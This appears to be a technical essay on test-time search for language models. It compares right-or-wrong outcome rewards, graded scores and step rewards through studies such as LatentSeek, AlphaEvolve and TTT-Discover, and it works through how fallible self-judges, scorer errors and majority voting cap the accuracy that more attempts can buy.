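A search can improve steadily without step rewards if the outcome reward measures how good each finished attempt is, such as how fast a program runs. If the reward shows only whether the answer is right, all failed attempts look the same, so the search has no basis for choosing which to build on. It can still succeed by making more attempts. A method called LatentSeek seems to do better than repeated attempts alone with a right-or-wrong reward, but its gains probably come from extra attempts and from using the reward to decide when to stop.

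### How LatentSeek revises a solution

Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden vector. Its last layer then turns this vector into a probability for every possible token. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, leave the model unchanged and search by adjusting these vectors. For each problem, LatentSeek works like this:

1. The model writes an ordinary solution, and the program keeps the hidden vectors behind the first part of it, usually 10% or 20% of the tokens.
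2. A scorer gives the finished solution a reward between −1 and 0.
3. If the reward is above a threshold, or the program has already made ten updates, it returns the solution.
4. Otherwise, it moves each of the kept vectors a little by policy gradient, a method that makes tokens more or less likely depending on the reward that followed them.
5. The program turns the new vectors into tokens, the model writes the rest of the solution from there, and the process returns to step 2.

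The update for the vector zₜ behind token xₜ is

zₜ ← zₜ + η × R × (the gradient of ln π(xₜ | zₜ)),

where R is the reward for the whole solution, η sets the size of the move, and π(xₜ | zₜ) is the token's probability given its vector. The gradient is the direction that raises this probability fastest. R is never positive, so an update either makes the current tokens less likely or, when R = 0, changes nothing.

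In one of the paper's examples, a model has to add up three months of downloads. Its first solution begins with "To find the total number" and ends with the wrong answer, 213. After the updates, the solution begins with "First solve the total downloads of downloads" and ends with the right answer, 366. Suppose the first vector originally gave "To" a probability of 60% and "First" 30%. A reward of −1 lowers the probability of "To" until "First" becomes more likely, and the model then continues from "First". The reward moves the search away from "To" without indicating that "First" is the better word.

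The new beginnings are often garbled, because the program moves each vector separately.

### Two rewards, two curves

Li and colleagues tested five Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used two prompts, one asking for the answer in a box and the other for a reply in JSON, a structured data format.

In the main version, the model generates its own reward by answering true-or-false questions about its solution: whether the final answer is correct, whether the calculations are correct, whether the solution addresses the problem, and whether it reaches a definite answer. Most first solutions pass, so this version makes fewer than two updates per problem on average. In the other version, the program compares the final answer with the true one and gives a reward of 0 if they match and −1 if they don't.

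The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models and both prompts.

| Test | No search | Self-generated reward | True answer as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| MATH-500 | 53.3% | 57.8% | 75.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 13.0% |

On GSM8K, accuracy kept rising with more updates when the reward was based on the true answer. With the self-generated reward, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, although Li and colleagues report that it began to rise again after many more updates. They attribute the plateau to errors in the self-generated reward, which agreed with the truth for 82.7% of attempts. Agreement ranged from 77.2% for the smallest model to 89.8% for the largest.

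From the curve that kept rising, they conclude that search can scale without dense rewards in their setting.

### What the perfect check contributes

The better version uses the true answer to the test problem, which nobody would have when solving a new one. This is reasonable as an idealised case, since some real tasks have a reliable way to check answers. But the experiment doesn't show that a right-or-wrong reward can guide a search, because every wrong attempt gets the same reward of −1.

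In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues gave every attempt a constant reward of −1, whether it was right or wrong. On GSM8K with the JSON prompt, average accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 61.6% without search and 77.2% with the self-generated reward. The small gain over no search came from the smallest model, which rose from 15.3% to 29.5%, while the average of the other four fell from 73.1% to 71.3%. The smallest model gets 68.1% with the other prompt, so its main difficulty was probably the JSON format.

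With the same settings, a search that uses the true answer and one that uses a constant reward make the same updates until they reach a correct answer. The first search then stops, while the second continues and may lose the answer. The advantage of using the true answer therefore comes from stopping once the search is correct.

Stopping at the first right answer can be a very large advantage. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 30% chance of being right. A search that makes ten attempts and returns the last one is right 30% of the time, while a search that makes up to ten attempts and stops at the first right answer succeeds 97% of the time, even though its attempts are no better. The 97% is the search's coverage, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is right.

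Coverage can't fall as a search continues, because a solved problem stays solved. It should therefore rise with any method that keeps producing different attempts. If the attempts were actually improving, later ones would be more likely to be right than earlier ones, and there is little sign of that in the constant-reward experiment.

#### The missing baseline

The paper doesn't include the natural comparison, which is to write new solutions from scratch and stop at the first right one. This would show whether moving hidden vectors finds right answers faster than ordinary sampling. The appendix compares LatentSeek with best-of-10, but there the model's own judgement chooses among the ten solutions.

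Another baseline adds random noise to the hidden vectors and scores about the same as no search. Li and colleagues treat LatentSeek's higher score as evidence that the gradient gives useful guidance. But the program adds the noise only once, so the comparison is between a single altered attempt and a search that can make up to ten updates and stop when a result scores well enough.

The best-of-10 comparison is better evidence that changing the vectors helps. With the JSON prompt and the same kind of self-generated reward, LatentSeek got 77.2% on GSM8K and best-of-10 got 66.7%. Excluding the smallest model reduces the lead from 10.5 points to 3.9. On MATH-500, LatentSeek led by 3.2 points. LatentSeek may produce a more useful variety of attempts than ordinary sampling, especially since it changes the beginning of each solution. When it instead changed vectors starting 40% of the way through,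 its average gain over no search on GSM8K fell from 12.7 points to 5.2.

The settings may have helped too. For the smallest model with the JSON prompt, the step size η was 10, compared with 0.03 or 0.05 in the other GSM8K runs with this reward. If Li and colleagues chose these step sizes by looking at test results, the comparison favours their method.

An outcome reward also has to be accurate. When a trained outcome reward model supplied the reward, LatentSeek scored only 64.8% on GSM8K with the JSON prompt, about three points higher than without search.

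#### 256 attempts with the answer available

In a longer test, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model made up to 256 updates per problem, with the true answer as the reward. It solved 82.8% of MATH-500 using 61.8 updates on average. Liu and colleagues got 81.8% from the same model with 256 samples and a PRM. Li and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that searching over hidden vectors is more efficient.

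But Liu and colleagues' search had to choose an answer without access to the correct one. To score 81.8%, it must have generated a correct solution for at least that share of the 500 problems. With a perfect checker, it would have needed correct solutions to only five more problems to match the higher score. It probably generated those too, because trained scorers often miss correct solutions. A perfect checker would also have let it stop at the first correct solution, which would have reduced its average number of samples.

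The 2024 AIME result shows how much a perfect check can raise a score. The small model solved 7 of the 30 problems (23.3%), while GPT-4o scored 9.3% without search. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed 256 different numbers at random for each problem and had the same check would solve 25.6% of the problems on average.

The conclusion that dense rewards are unnecessary is correct in the narrow sense that a search can gain a lot without them if a perfect check exists and the model sometimes succeeds. Brown and colleagues had already found this with software repairs. But none of these experiments compares a search that scores steps accurately with one that doesn't, so we can't tell from them how many attempts step rewards would have saved.

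### Right-or-wrong scores and graded scores

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes using an automatic check to find either the program p with the highest score V(p) or a proof that a checker accepts. Both checks apply to finished work, but two unsuccessful programs can have different scores, while two failed proofs both get 0.

In the earlier coin example, only a string of 20 zeros is correct, so a search that can only accept or reject finished strings has to try about a million of them on average.

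Now suppose the score is the number of zeros in the finished string. The search can start with a random string, change one randomly chosen symbol at a time, and keep only the changes that raise the score. If ten symbols are wrong at first, the chance that a change helps is 10/20, then 9/20, and so on down to 1/20. The expected number of strings to test is

20/10 + 20/9 + … + 20/1 ≈ 59.

The search scores only finished strings, and it checks whether a symbol was right by comparing the scores of two strings that differ only in that symbol.

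This works because every correct symbol raises the score. On real problems, an improvement may require several changes that each make the result worse on their own, and a search that accepts only improvements will then get stuck.

### Building on the best programs so far

Several systems, including Google DeepMind's FunSearch (January 2024) and its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), use graded scores to search for better programs. *CVEvolve* (2026) describes FunSearch as a combination of a language model that writes code, a program that evaluates the code, and a population of earlier candidates. AlphaEvolve applies the idea to a wider range of problems.

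According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve starts with a few simple programs. It gives some of the better-scoring ones to a language model, which writes altered versions. The system runs and scores the new programs, then builds the next round from the best of them. In mathematics, the programs mostly searched for the desired object, such as a good arrangement of points, instead of writing it out directly.

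Best-of-N uses scores only to choose the final answer. AlphaEvolve also uses them to choose which programs later attempts start from. Each program is a finished solution, but it can also be an intermediate step towards a better one. Its outcome score therefore guides the chain of revisions much as a step reward would, without the system needing to score half-written programs.

#### TTT-Discover

These systems change the candidates but not the language model that writes them. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, treat extra computation and changes to the model's state as two separate ways to improve results at test time. TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, introduced, combines them by training a model on the very problem it is trying to solve. One round works like this:

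1. The program chooses eight starting points from the candidates found so far.
2. The model writes 64 new attempts from each, or 512 in all.
3. The program runs and scores every attempt. When the goal is speed, the reward is proportional to 1 divided by the running time, or 0 if the program gives wrong results.
4. Training adjusts the model to make the best attempts more likely.

After 50 rounds, the model has made 25,600 attempts, at a cost of about $500 per problem.

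To choose starting points, the program ranks each earlier candidate s by

Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best reward that any attempt starting from s has achieved, or the reward for s itself if the search hasn't built on s yet. P(s) is larger for candidates with higher rewards, n(s) is the number of times the search has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of times it has built on any candidate, and c is a constant. The rule resembles the Monte Carlo tree search rule, but it uses the best result instead of the average because the aim is to find one excellent solution.

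Training has the same aim. It weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is the reward. With β = 10, an attempt with a reward of 1.2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a reward of 1.0. The program adjusts β for each starting point.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on a GPU kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. The kernel performs an operation used in AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. Every version of the method made the same number of attempts.

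| New attempts start from | Training during the search | Running time of the best kernel |
|---|---|---|
| scratch | none (best-of-25,600) | 5,352 µs |
| scratch | favours the best attempts | 5,274 µs |
| earlier candidates | none | 2,061 µs |
| earlier candidates | raises the average reward | 1,986 µs |
| earlier candidates | favours the best attempts | 1,203 µs |

The best human entry took 1,371 µs. Building on earlier candidates made the kernel 2.6 times as fast without training. Training made almost no difference when each attempt started from scratch, but it made the kernel another 1.7 times as fast when the search built on earlier candidates. Each figure comes from the best kernel in one run, so the small differences could be luck.

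Resampling did much better on a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955, about splitting a list of numbers into two groups so that no difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. The goal is to prove as low a bound as possible. The best human result was 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve had lowered it to 0.380924. Best-of-25,600 reached 0.380906 and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. Each attempt was a program that could run its own numerical optimisation for up to ten minutes, so even a program written from scratch could use the graded score.

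TTT-Discover didn't set a record on every problem. AlphaEvolve's bound remained better on a related mathematical problem, and TTT-Discover's results were no better than the top human entry in a second kernel competition.

#### When training on the problem hurts

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) reports that sampling beats training on GPU kernels. It compares best-of-64 with one to five rounds of further training on five problems. The language model was the same one used in TTT-Discover, with some earlier training on kernel tasks. Each method used 320 attempts in total. Best-of-64 found a correct kernel that was faster than the standard one for all five problems, while the success rate after training was 30.6%.

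Best-of-64 counts as successful if any of the 64 attempts succeeds, but by the paper's definition the 30.6% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded. Before the extra training, that share was 53.3%. Training did make the average attempt worse, which Barnes attributes to the model settling on mediocre solutions that had worked early. But comparing the 30.6% with the best-of-64 figure doesn't show whether the best attempt from the training run was worse than the best of 64.

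The result also fits the tests of TTT-Discover, where training from scratch barely helped. Barnes's attempts didn't build on earlier kernels, and he trained for at most five rounds instead of 50. His target was also easier, since 16 samples were almost always enough to beat the standard kernel.

### A graded score has to distinguish the current attempts

A graded score won't help much if it is nearly the same for every current attempt. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compares four rewards for training a model during a search, on one image-classification task and two games. The results below are averages on a scale where 0 is the starting program's score and 1 is the best human score.

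| Reward | Average result |
|---|---|
| 1 for beating the starting program, otherwise 0 | 0.21 |
| 1 for beating a stricter target, otherwise 0 | 0.29 |
| Four levels, with a fixed threshold for the highest | 0.29 |
| Four levels, with a threshold that moves with recent scores | 1.03 |

Using four levels instead of two made no difference while the threshold was fixed. If every attempt clears a fixed threshold, or none does, the threshold doesn't separate better attempts from worse ones. A threshold that rises with the scores continues to separate them. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three tasks, but the comparison suggests that adding levels isn't enough on its own.

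Designing a useful score can also take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts who used AlphaEvolve in mathematics spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led it to valid solutions. Rewarding only the final answer removes the need to label steps, but people must instead specify exactly what makes a finished solution good.

A search can still produce something that scores well but has other problems. *CVEvolve* warns that a program may overfit the data used to score it, so the final test needs separate data. TTT-Discover's fast kernel stores some numbers at lower precision. The competition's rules allow this, but the organisers noted that it could cause numerical problems in full-scale use.

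### A final score outperformed step rewards in layout design

A study of graphic design directly compares outcome and step rewards, although in training instead of search. *Seeing is Improving* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to place text on a background image. The model writes code for a layout, receives the resulting image, and revises the code until it accepts the layout or reaches the round limit.

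One version received a reward only for the final layout. The other received rewards for the quality of its first layout, for each improvement over the best earlier one, and for stopping at a good point. Both improved at about the same rate for the first 250 training steps. After that, the version with step rewards stopped improving and then got worse, while the version rewarded only for its final layout kept improving until training ended.

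| Training reward | First layout | Final layout | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layout only | 0.542 | 0.602 | 0.060 |
| Rewards for each round | 0.494 | 0.524 | 0.031 |

The scores in the table come from a trained reward model that rates the whole layout. The same model supplied most of the training reward, but outcome-only training also scored higher (0.938 to 0.924) on a separate test of how accurately a program could read the text.

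This is good evidence that a model can learn to revise its work from a final score alone. The evidence against step rewards is weaker, because Guo and colleagues tested only one complicated formula for them. It rewarded each round only for its own result, so a first layout earned nothing for making a later improvement possible. It also gave a fixed bonus of 0.7, far more than the typical gain from revising, for ending with a layout at least as good as all the earlier ones.

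The formula may also contain an error. Guo and colleagues intended one term to discourage the model from stopping too early, but the printed term has the opposite sign, so it rewards the model for stopping early with a layout worse than the best in its group. If they trained with this version, the error alone could explain the decline.

The outcome reward in this study was also graded. A model that received only "acceptable" or "unacceptable" would have had much less information about whether a revision had helped.

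### What can a search do with a proof checker?

TTT-Discover can't yet use a proof checker as its source of reward, because the checker gives every failed proof the same score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the method works only with continuous rewards, and they call extending it to sparse and right-or-wrong rewards the most important direction for future work.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs a computer can check, gets around this difficulty by training on easier problems first. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a language model generates related but easier problems for each test problem, and AlphaProof trains on these with reinforcement learning before returning to the original.

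Suppose a system proves the original statement once in 100,000 attempts and an easier version once in 20. A thousand attempts at the original would have about a 1% chance of producing a proof, so the system would have almost nothing to learn from. A thousand attempts at the easier version would produce about 50 proofs. If training on those raised the success rate on the original to 1 in 500, another thousand attempts would have an 86% chance of finding a proof. Each attempt is still scored only as right or wrong, but problems of different difficulty let the system improve gradually, which a single hard problem does not.

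AlphaProof and a geometry system called AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* reports that they scored 28 out of 42, in the silver-medal range, but took far longer than the contest allows.

AlphaProof evaluates partial proofs during its search as well as checking the final result. A proof checker can reject an invalid step immediately, but a valid step may still lead nowhere. AlphaProof therefore uses a learned value to judge which partial proofs are promising, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does for board positions. It learns this value from the results of its own proof attempts, so it needs no human step labels.

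## Why do self-generated rewards help early and then level off?

A model that judges its own answers can reject many of the wrong ones and try again, so the first few rounds of search help. But it also accepts some wrong answers, and the search then stops and returns them. Once nearly every problem has an accepted answer, a larger search budget changes almost nothing. LatentSeek's accuracy leveled off when the model generated its own reward, but kept rising when the reward was based on the true answer.

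### Where the ceiling comes from

Suppose each attempt at a problem is right with probability p. The judge accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. The search returns the first answer the judge accepts, or its last attempt if the budget runs out.

On any attempt, the chance of a right answer that the judge accepts is pa, and the chance of a wrong answer that it accepts is (1 − p)b. Every attempt is a fresh draw, so these odds are the same whether the search stops at attempt 2 or attempt 200. As the budget grows, accuracy therefore tends to

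pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

More attempts make it more likely that the judge accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. With p = 0.3, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the search does as follows:

| Attempts allowed | Fallible judge | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 43% | 51% |
| 5 | 58% | 83% |
| 10 | 63% | 97% |
| no limit | 63% | 100% |

The judge accepts 38% of all attempts here, and each extra attempt closes 38% of the remaining gap to the ceiling, so the second attempt adds almost 13 percentage points and the tenth adds 0.3.

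*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a more general version of this formula that also covers several models sharing one budget. That version counts a search that accepts nothing as a failure, so the example would start at 24% instead of 30%, but the ceiling is the same. This difference matters when the budget is small. An agent repairing real software succeeded 32.5% of the time with one attempt. Discarding attempts that a language model judged unlikely to work lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good repairs and there was no second attempt to replace them.

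The ceiling also depends on how hard the problem is for the model. With the same judge and p = 0.05, it falls to 17%. The judge multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b, which is 4 here, so odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7, and odds of 1 to 19 become only 4 to 19.

This judge is right about 80% of answers in both cases, yet the ceilings are 63% and 17%. Two judges with the same accuracy can also have different ceilings on the same problem. With p = 0.3, a stricter judge that accepts 45% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones is also correct 80% of the time, but its ceiling is 79%. It needs more attempts to approach that ceiling, so it is slightly behind after five attempts, at 56%, and ahead after ten, at 70%. We therefore can't work out where LatentSeek's curve should flatten just from knowing that its judge was right about 82.7% of attempts.

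### Wrong programs that pass the tests

The same ceiling applies to any check that sometimes accepts wrong work. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured it for short Python programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They sampled programs until one passed the benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether that program was correct. Some of the weaker models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling against the original tests would have let them catch up. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect.

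Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave 1 point for a correct program, subtracted 4 for a wrong one that passed, and gave 0 if none passed. For all four models they show, the best number of attempts was five or fewer, even if computation was free.

The limit is this low because easy problems tend to drop out first, even though each attempt at a given problem is as likely to succeed as the last. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems with p = 0.6 and p = 0.05, and the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts on the first attempt, 66% are right. By the sixth attempt, most of the problems without an accepted answer are hard ones, and only 26% of newly accepted answers are right. A user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would do better to stop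 before then.

Stronger models have a higher ceiling even though their mistakes are harder to catch. On one of the same benchmarks, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Presumably the stronger model's wrong programs are closer to correct. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and every correct program passed the tests, the ceilings would be 88% and 95%. The strong model's wrong programs are about twenty times as likely to pass, but it writes far fewer of them.

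If the reasoning matters, even checking against the true final answer is not enough, as in the face-mask example. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand, both for searches that scored whole solutions and for those that scored steps. The gap between the two kinds of marking persisted as the number of samples changed, and right answers with faulty reasoning were more common on harder problems.

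### Is checking easier than solving?

A self-generated reward can only help if the model accepts its right answers more often than its wrong ones. From the formula above, the most that search can add to the accuracy of one attempt is

p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This is zero when a = b. A judge that approves everything has a = b = 1, and the search then returns its first attempt.

Researchers often use the term "generation-verification gap" for how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) relate this gap to the fact that checking a solution to a computational problem can be much easier than finding one. In the knapsack problem, for instance, a model that adds reliably could judge its own attempts well.

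The gap can be small or absent on other questions. If a model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it may write this in its answer and then approve the answer for the same reason. Checking more carefully won't help unless the model uses information it didn't use the first time.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured self-checking on questions about medical images. After adjustment for other factors, the odds that the model misjudged an answer were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right. If the model rejected 2% of right answers, for example, it would accept about 53% of wrong ones. Keeping only the answers it accepted would then raise the odds of a right answer by a factor of less than two.

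The gap also tends to shrink on hard problems, where it would help search most. Feng and colleagues found that reasoning models judged solutions less well on problems they couldn't solve themselves. Hard problems then have a low ceiling both because p is low and because b is high.

### When the judge repeats its mistakes

We have assumed so far that the judge's errors are independent. If they were, taking the majority of nine judgements of each answer would be an easy way to raise the ceiling. A judge with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 would then accept 98% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, and the ceiling for p = 0.3 would rise from 63% to 96%.

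Now suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and the judge always accepts both and rejects everything else. The search returns the right answer 43% of the time (30/70), however many attempts it makes. Asking the judge nine times about each answer doesn't help, because it gives the same judgement every time.

Real judges fall between these cases. Iyengar used released verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of one, with each verdict from a judge picked at random, raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The average ceiling stayed at about 72%.

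On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges disagreed more about wrong answers. Nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the average ceiling from 57% to 64%. Iyengar proves that, for any given problem, extra verdicts lower the ceiling if they multiply b by more than they multiply a. A majority vote amplifies what most judges already think of an answer, so it helps with mistakes that only a few of them make.

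Repeated mistakes also make averages misleading. Suppose the judge accepts every wrong answer on a fifth of the problems and none on the rest. Its average b is still 20%, but with p = 0.3 and a = 0.8, the average ceiling is 85% instead of 63%. The search eventually succeeds every time on four fifths of the problems, but its success rate on the others levels off at 26%, below the 30% for a single attempt. In Iyengar's tests on GPQA with 64 attempts, the gain from the extra verdicts was 4.8 points. The predicted gain was 10.0 points using average error rates and 4.6 points using each problem's own rates.

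### What happens when models rank their own work?

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurements of how models judge their own solutions. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, wrote 128 solutions to each problem in a set covering competition mathematics, programming and puzzles, then scored those solutions repeatedly.

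They look at pairs of one right and one wrong solution. If q is the chance that the scoring ranks the wrong one at least as high, they split this error into two parts:

q = q² + q(1 − q).

The term q² is the squared bias, and q(1 − q) is the variance, which is large when the ranking keeps changing between runs. If one round of scoring misorders a pair 30% of the time, averaging many rounds will usually order it correctly, and both terms go to zero. If one round misorders a pair 70% of the time, averaging produces the wrong order. The variance still goes to zero, but the squared bias rises from 0.49 to 1.

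In the experiments, variance kept falling as the models used more compute for scoring, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Extrapolating the trend, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error. So the early gains come largely from averaging out inconsistent judgements, and the gains level off because the model consistently ranks some pairs in the wrong order.

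With the best scoring method, the accuracy of the models' choices levelled off 14.3 points below coverage on average. A larger model did better but didn't close the gap. When Gemini-3.1-Pro compared summaries of its eight attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage.

The same limit appeared when models scored partial solutions. In one search, the model judged its unfinished solutions every 2,048 tokens and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. Judging each one up to three times instead of once improved final accuracy by 2 to 6 points, but accuracy still fell short of coverage. On programming problems, the search beat two others by 10 points. Those also pruned partial solutions, one using a trained PRM and the other using the model's token probabilities. The comparison didn't include a method that judged only finished solutions with the same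 compute, so we can't tell what the step scores added.

### Levelling off is different from getting worse

Best-of-N can get worse with a larger budget because it picks the highest-scoring answer instead of one that is good enough. A search that stops at the first accepted answer avoids this, provided the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones on that problem.

Suppose a model's answers to a problem come in three kinds:

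| Answer | Share of attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30% | 0.80 |
| Wrong, and the scorer can tell | 69% | 0.40 |
| Wrong, but very convincing | 1% | 0.95 |

Best-of-N is right if the samples include a right answer and no convincing wrong one, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N. This probability is 30% for one sample and 88% for ten, but it falls to 37% for a hundred and under 1% for five hundred, even as the winning score keeps rising. If the program instead returned the first answer with a score above 0.6, its accuracy would level off at 97% with the same scorer.

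This is over-optimisation: pushing an imperfect score so high that the thing it is supposed to measure gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without having to pay for human judgements at every point. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges, and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. They then used the smaller models to choose among up to 60,000 answers and checked the choices with the large one. The true score, meaning the large model's, first rose and then fell. For best-of-N it followed

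true score = d × (α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Since d grows very slowly with the number of samples, N, the decline after the peak can also be slow. If the peak came at 1,000 samples, a search with 60,000 would still keep about 91% of the peak gain. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks.

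Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unusual answers, which the scorer's training didn't prepare it to judge. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the scorer may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. As with beam search, random errors in the score don't explain the fall. If each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width, an answer that scores 4 points above average has a true quality about 2 points above average. Picking higher scores then gives smaller gains than expected but never a loss.

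Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how large the damage can be. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores over the model's own answers, with scores between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants, best-of-N falls short of a good alternative way of answering by at most

C × ln(1/ε) / N + ε√N,

where C measures how rarely the model produces answers as good as the alternative's. Drawing more samples makes the first term smaller, because good answers turn up more often, and the second term larger.

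The √N comes from rare answers with large scoring errors. An ε of 0.05 allows one answer in 400 to be worthless but get a perfect score, since 1/400 = 0.05². A search with 400 samples then has a 63% chance of finding at least one such answer, so the average error is a poor guide to the quality of the answers best-of-N will choose.

Their remedy is to stop always taking the top score. The program gives each answer the weight

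max(0, score − λ) / β,

where β is a setting that someone chooses and λ is a cut-off that makes the average weight equal to 1. It then goes through the samples and returns the first one that passes a random draw, with a chance of passing in proportion to its weight. In the example above, β = 0.0635 gives a cut-off of 0.6. A convincing wrong answer then has less than twice the weight of a right one, so it remains rare, and the program returns a right answer about 94% of the time, however many samples it draws. But if β is below 0.0015, the cut-off rises above 0.80 and only the convincing wrong answers are left.

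Huang and colleagues compared this method with best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, using answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy with four reward models.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
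| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The method prevented the loss with the weakest scorer and made little difference with the two best ones. Using a better scorer helped much more than using a bad one more carefully. The comparison with best-of-N somewhat favours the method, because the table uses the best β for each case but doesn't include smaller values of N for best-of-N.

For trained scorers, the amount of training data also sets a limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study scorers that learn from comparisons between pairs of answers. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

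σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2m)),

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the amount of optimisation (the d² of Gao and colleagues) and m is the number of comparisons relevant to the question. Once K passes the second quantity, further search can't raise the limit. More data can, but slowly. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises it by 38%. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, a curve of this shape fitted the results closely.

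### Using the model's own confidence

Some self-generated rewards involve no judging. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang and colleagues study the simplest one, the log probability the model gives its own answer. They use "sharpening" to mean any process that shifts a model towards the answers it is most certain of.

With this reward, the ideal result of training replaces each answer's probability π with a number proportional to π^(1 + 1/β), where a smaller β means stronger sharpening. Suppose a model has only three possible answers:

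| | Original | β = 1 | β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 50% | 66% | 92% |
| Answer B | 30% | 24% | 7% |
| Answer C | 20% | 11% | 1% |

Sharpening never changes how the model's answers rank by probability. It raises accuracy from 50% to 92% if A is right, but lowers it from 30% to 7% if B is right. The reward adds no new information, so it can only shift probability toward the answer that was already most likely.

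A self-generated reward can still help, because a model doesn't always produce its most probable answer. Suppose a model starts a solution with "First" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. After "First" it has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete solution has a probability of 6%. After "Let" it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36%. A program that picks the most likely word at each point starts with "First" and misses the most likely solution. Finding that solution can require a search, and the problem is NP-hard in the worst case.

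Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often did better than choosing the most probable token at each step. Using probability as the reward works only when correct solutions tend to be more probable than wrong ones, as they were for a small Phi model on MATH. Once the search has found the most probable solution, more searching can't increase the reward, even if that solution is wrong.

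A model's confidence in a whole text can also differ from its confidence in the answer. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions reach 147, through thousands of different wordings that are each very unlikely. Another 10% reach 140, mostly through the same wording. The most probable single text then gives 140, even though a majority vote gives 147.

### Using agreement

Majority voting, which rewards an answer for appearing often, also has a ceiling. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that accuracy over a set of problems must then approach the share of problems on which that answer is right.

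As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of a majority vote on each problem moves towards 0% or 100%. Suppose the right answer has a 45% share of the samples, the leading wrong answer has 35%, and the rest are scattered. The vote is right about 71% of the time with 25 samples, 87% with 100 and 99% with 400. If the two shares are swapped, it is right about 29%, 13% and 1% of the time. Across many problems, these gains and losses can cancel, leaving average accuracy flat. The early gains come from problems where the right answer has a clear lead, because a few samples are enough to show that lead.

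Bay and Yearick measured this on MATH-500 with 256 solutions per problem from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One attempt was right about 27% of the time. The vote reached 45% by about 64 samples and hardly changed after that, while coverage rose to 88%. The model solved only 20% of the problems in more than half of its attempts, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the right answer was in the minority but still won because the wrong answers were split.

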